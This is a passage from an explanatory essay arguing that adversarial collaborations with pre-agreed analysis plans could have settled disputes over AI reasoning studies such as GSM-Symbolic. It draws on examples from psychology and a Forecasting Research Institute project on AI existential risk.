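An agreed plan of analysis would have exposed the weakness in the GSM-Symbolic comparison before anyone ran a model. The dispute arose because Mirzadeh and colleagues generated thousands of new questions but compared them with only 100 originals. Under the approximation used in the critics' z-test, a team would need about 330 original questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.9-point drop. The calculation is 0.146 × (2.8 / 0.059)², where 0.146 is the variance of a single answer at 82% accuracy and 2.8 is the usual multiplier for a 0.05 threshold and 80% power. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, which is enough, though writing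 230 more templates would have taken considerable work. A plan could also have specified in advance whether an arithmetic slip would count as a failure of reasoning.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and commit to it before they see the results. In psychology, for example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) tested rival hypotheses about political ideology and how readily people revise their beliefs in light of evidence. It used two studies with 6,181 participants and a plan registered in advance.

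Adversarial collaborations seldom convert anyone to the other side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. That may be the most one could have hoped for from a collaboration between Apple and its critics, which might have established that a model fails at 8 disks when it has to write every move and succeeds when it can use code.

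Opponents may be able to agree only on a test that neither side cares much about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to peripheral tests. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know how models reason unaided, while Chan wanted to judge the whole system with its tools. A compromise that allowed only some tools might have satisfied neither side.

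### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach on a larger disagreement about AI. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and generalist forecasters had given very different estimates of the major risks to humanity. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular, to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the "concerned" group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%.

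The concerned group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the sceptics' 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832. To reach the concerned group's view, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times more likely to appear if the catastrophe were coming than if it were not.

The participants studied new information and each other's arguments throughout the project, but their beliefs did not change dramatically. The journalist Dylan Matthews therefore concluded that missing information and unfamiliarity with the other side could not be the main causes of the disagreement. The team later published the work in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration.

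The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how researchers in general would respond. Its question was also harder to resolve than most disputes over capability studies. No experiment run in 2023 could settle what happens by 2100, so the participants had only arguments and indirect evidence. In a dispute over whether a model can solve a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, both sides could see the answer the same day, provided they first agreed on the prompt, the tools and what would count as success.
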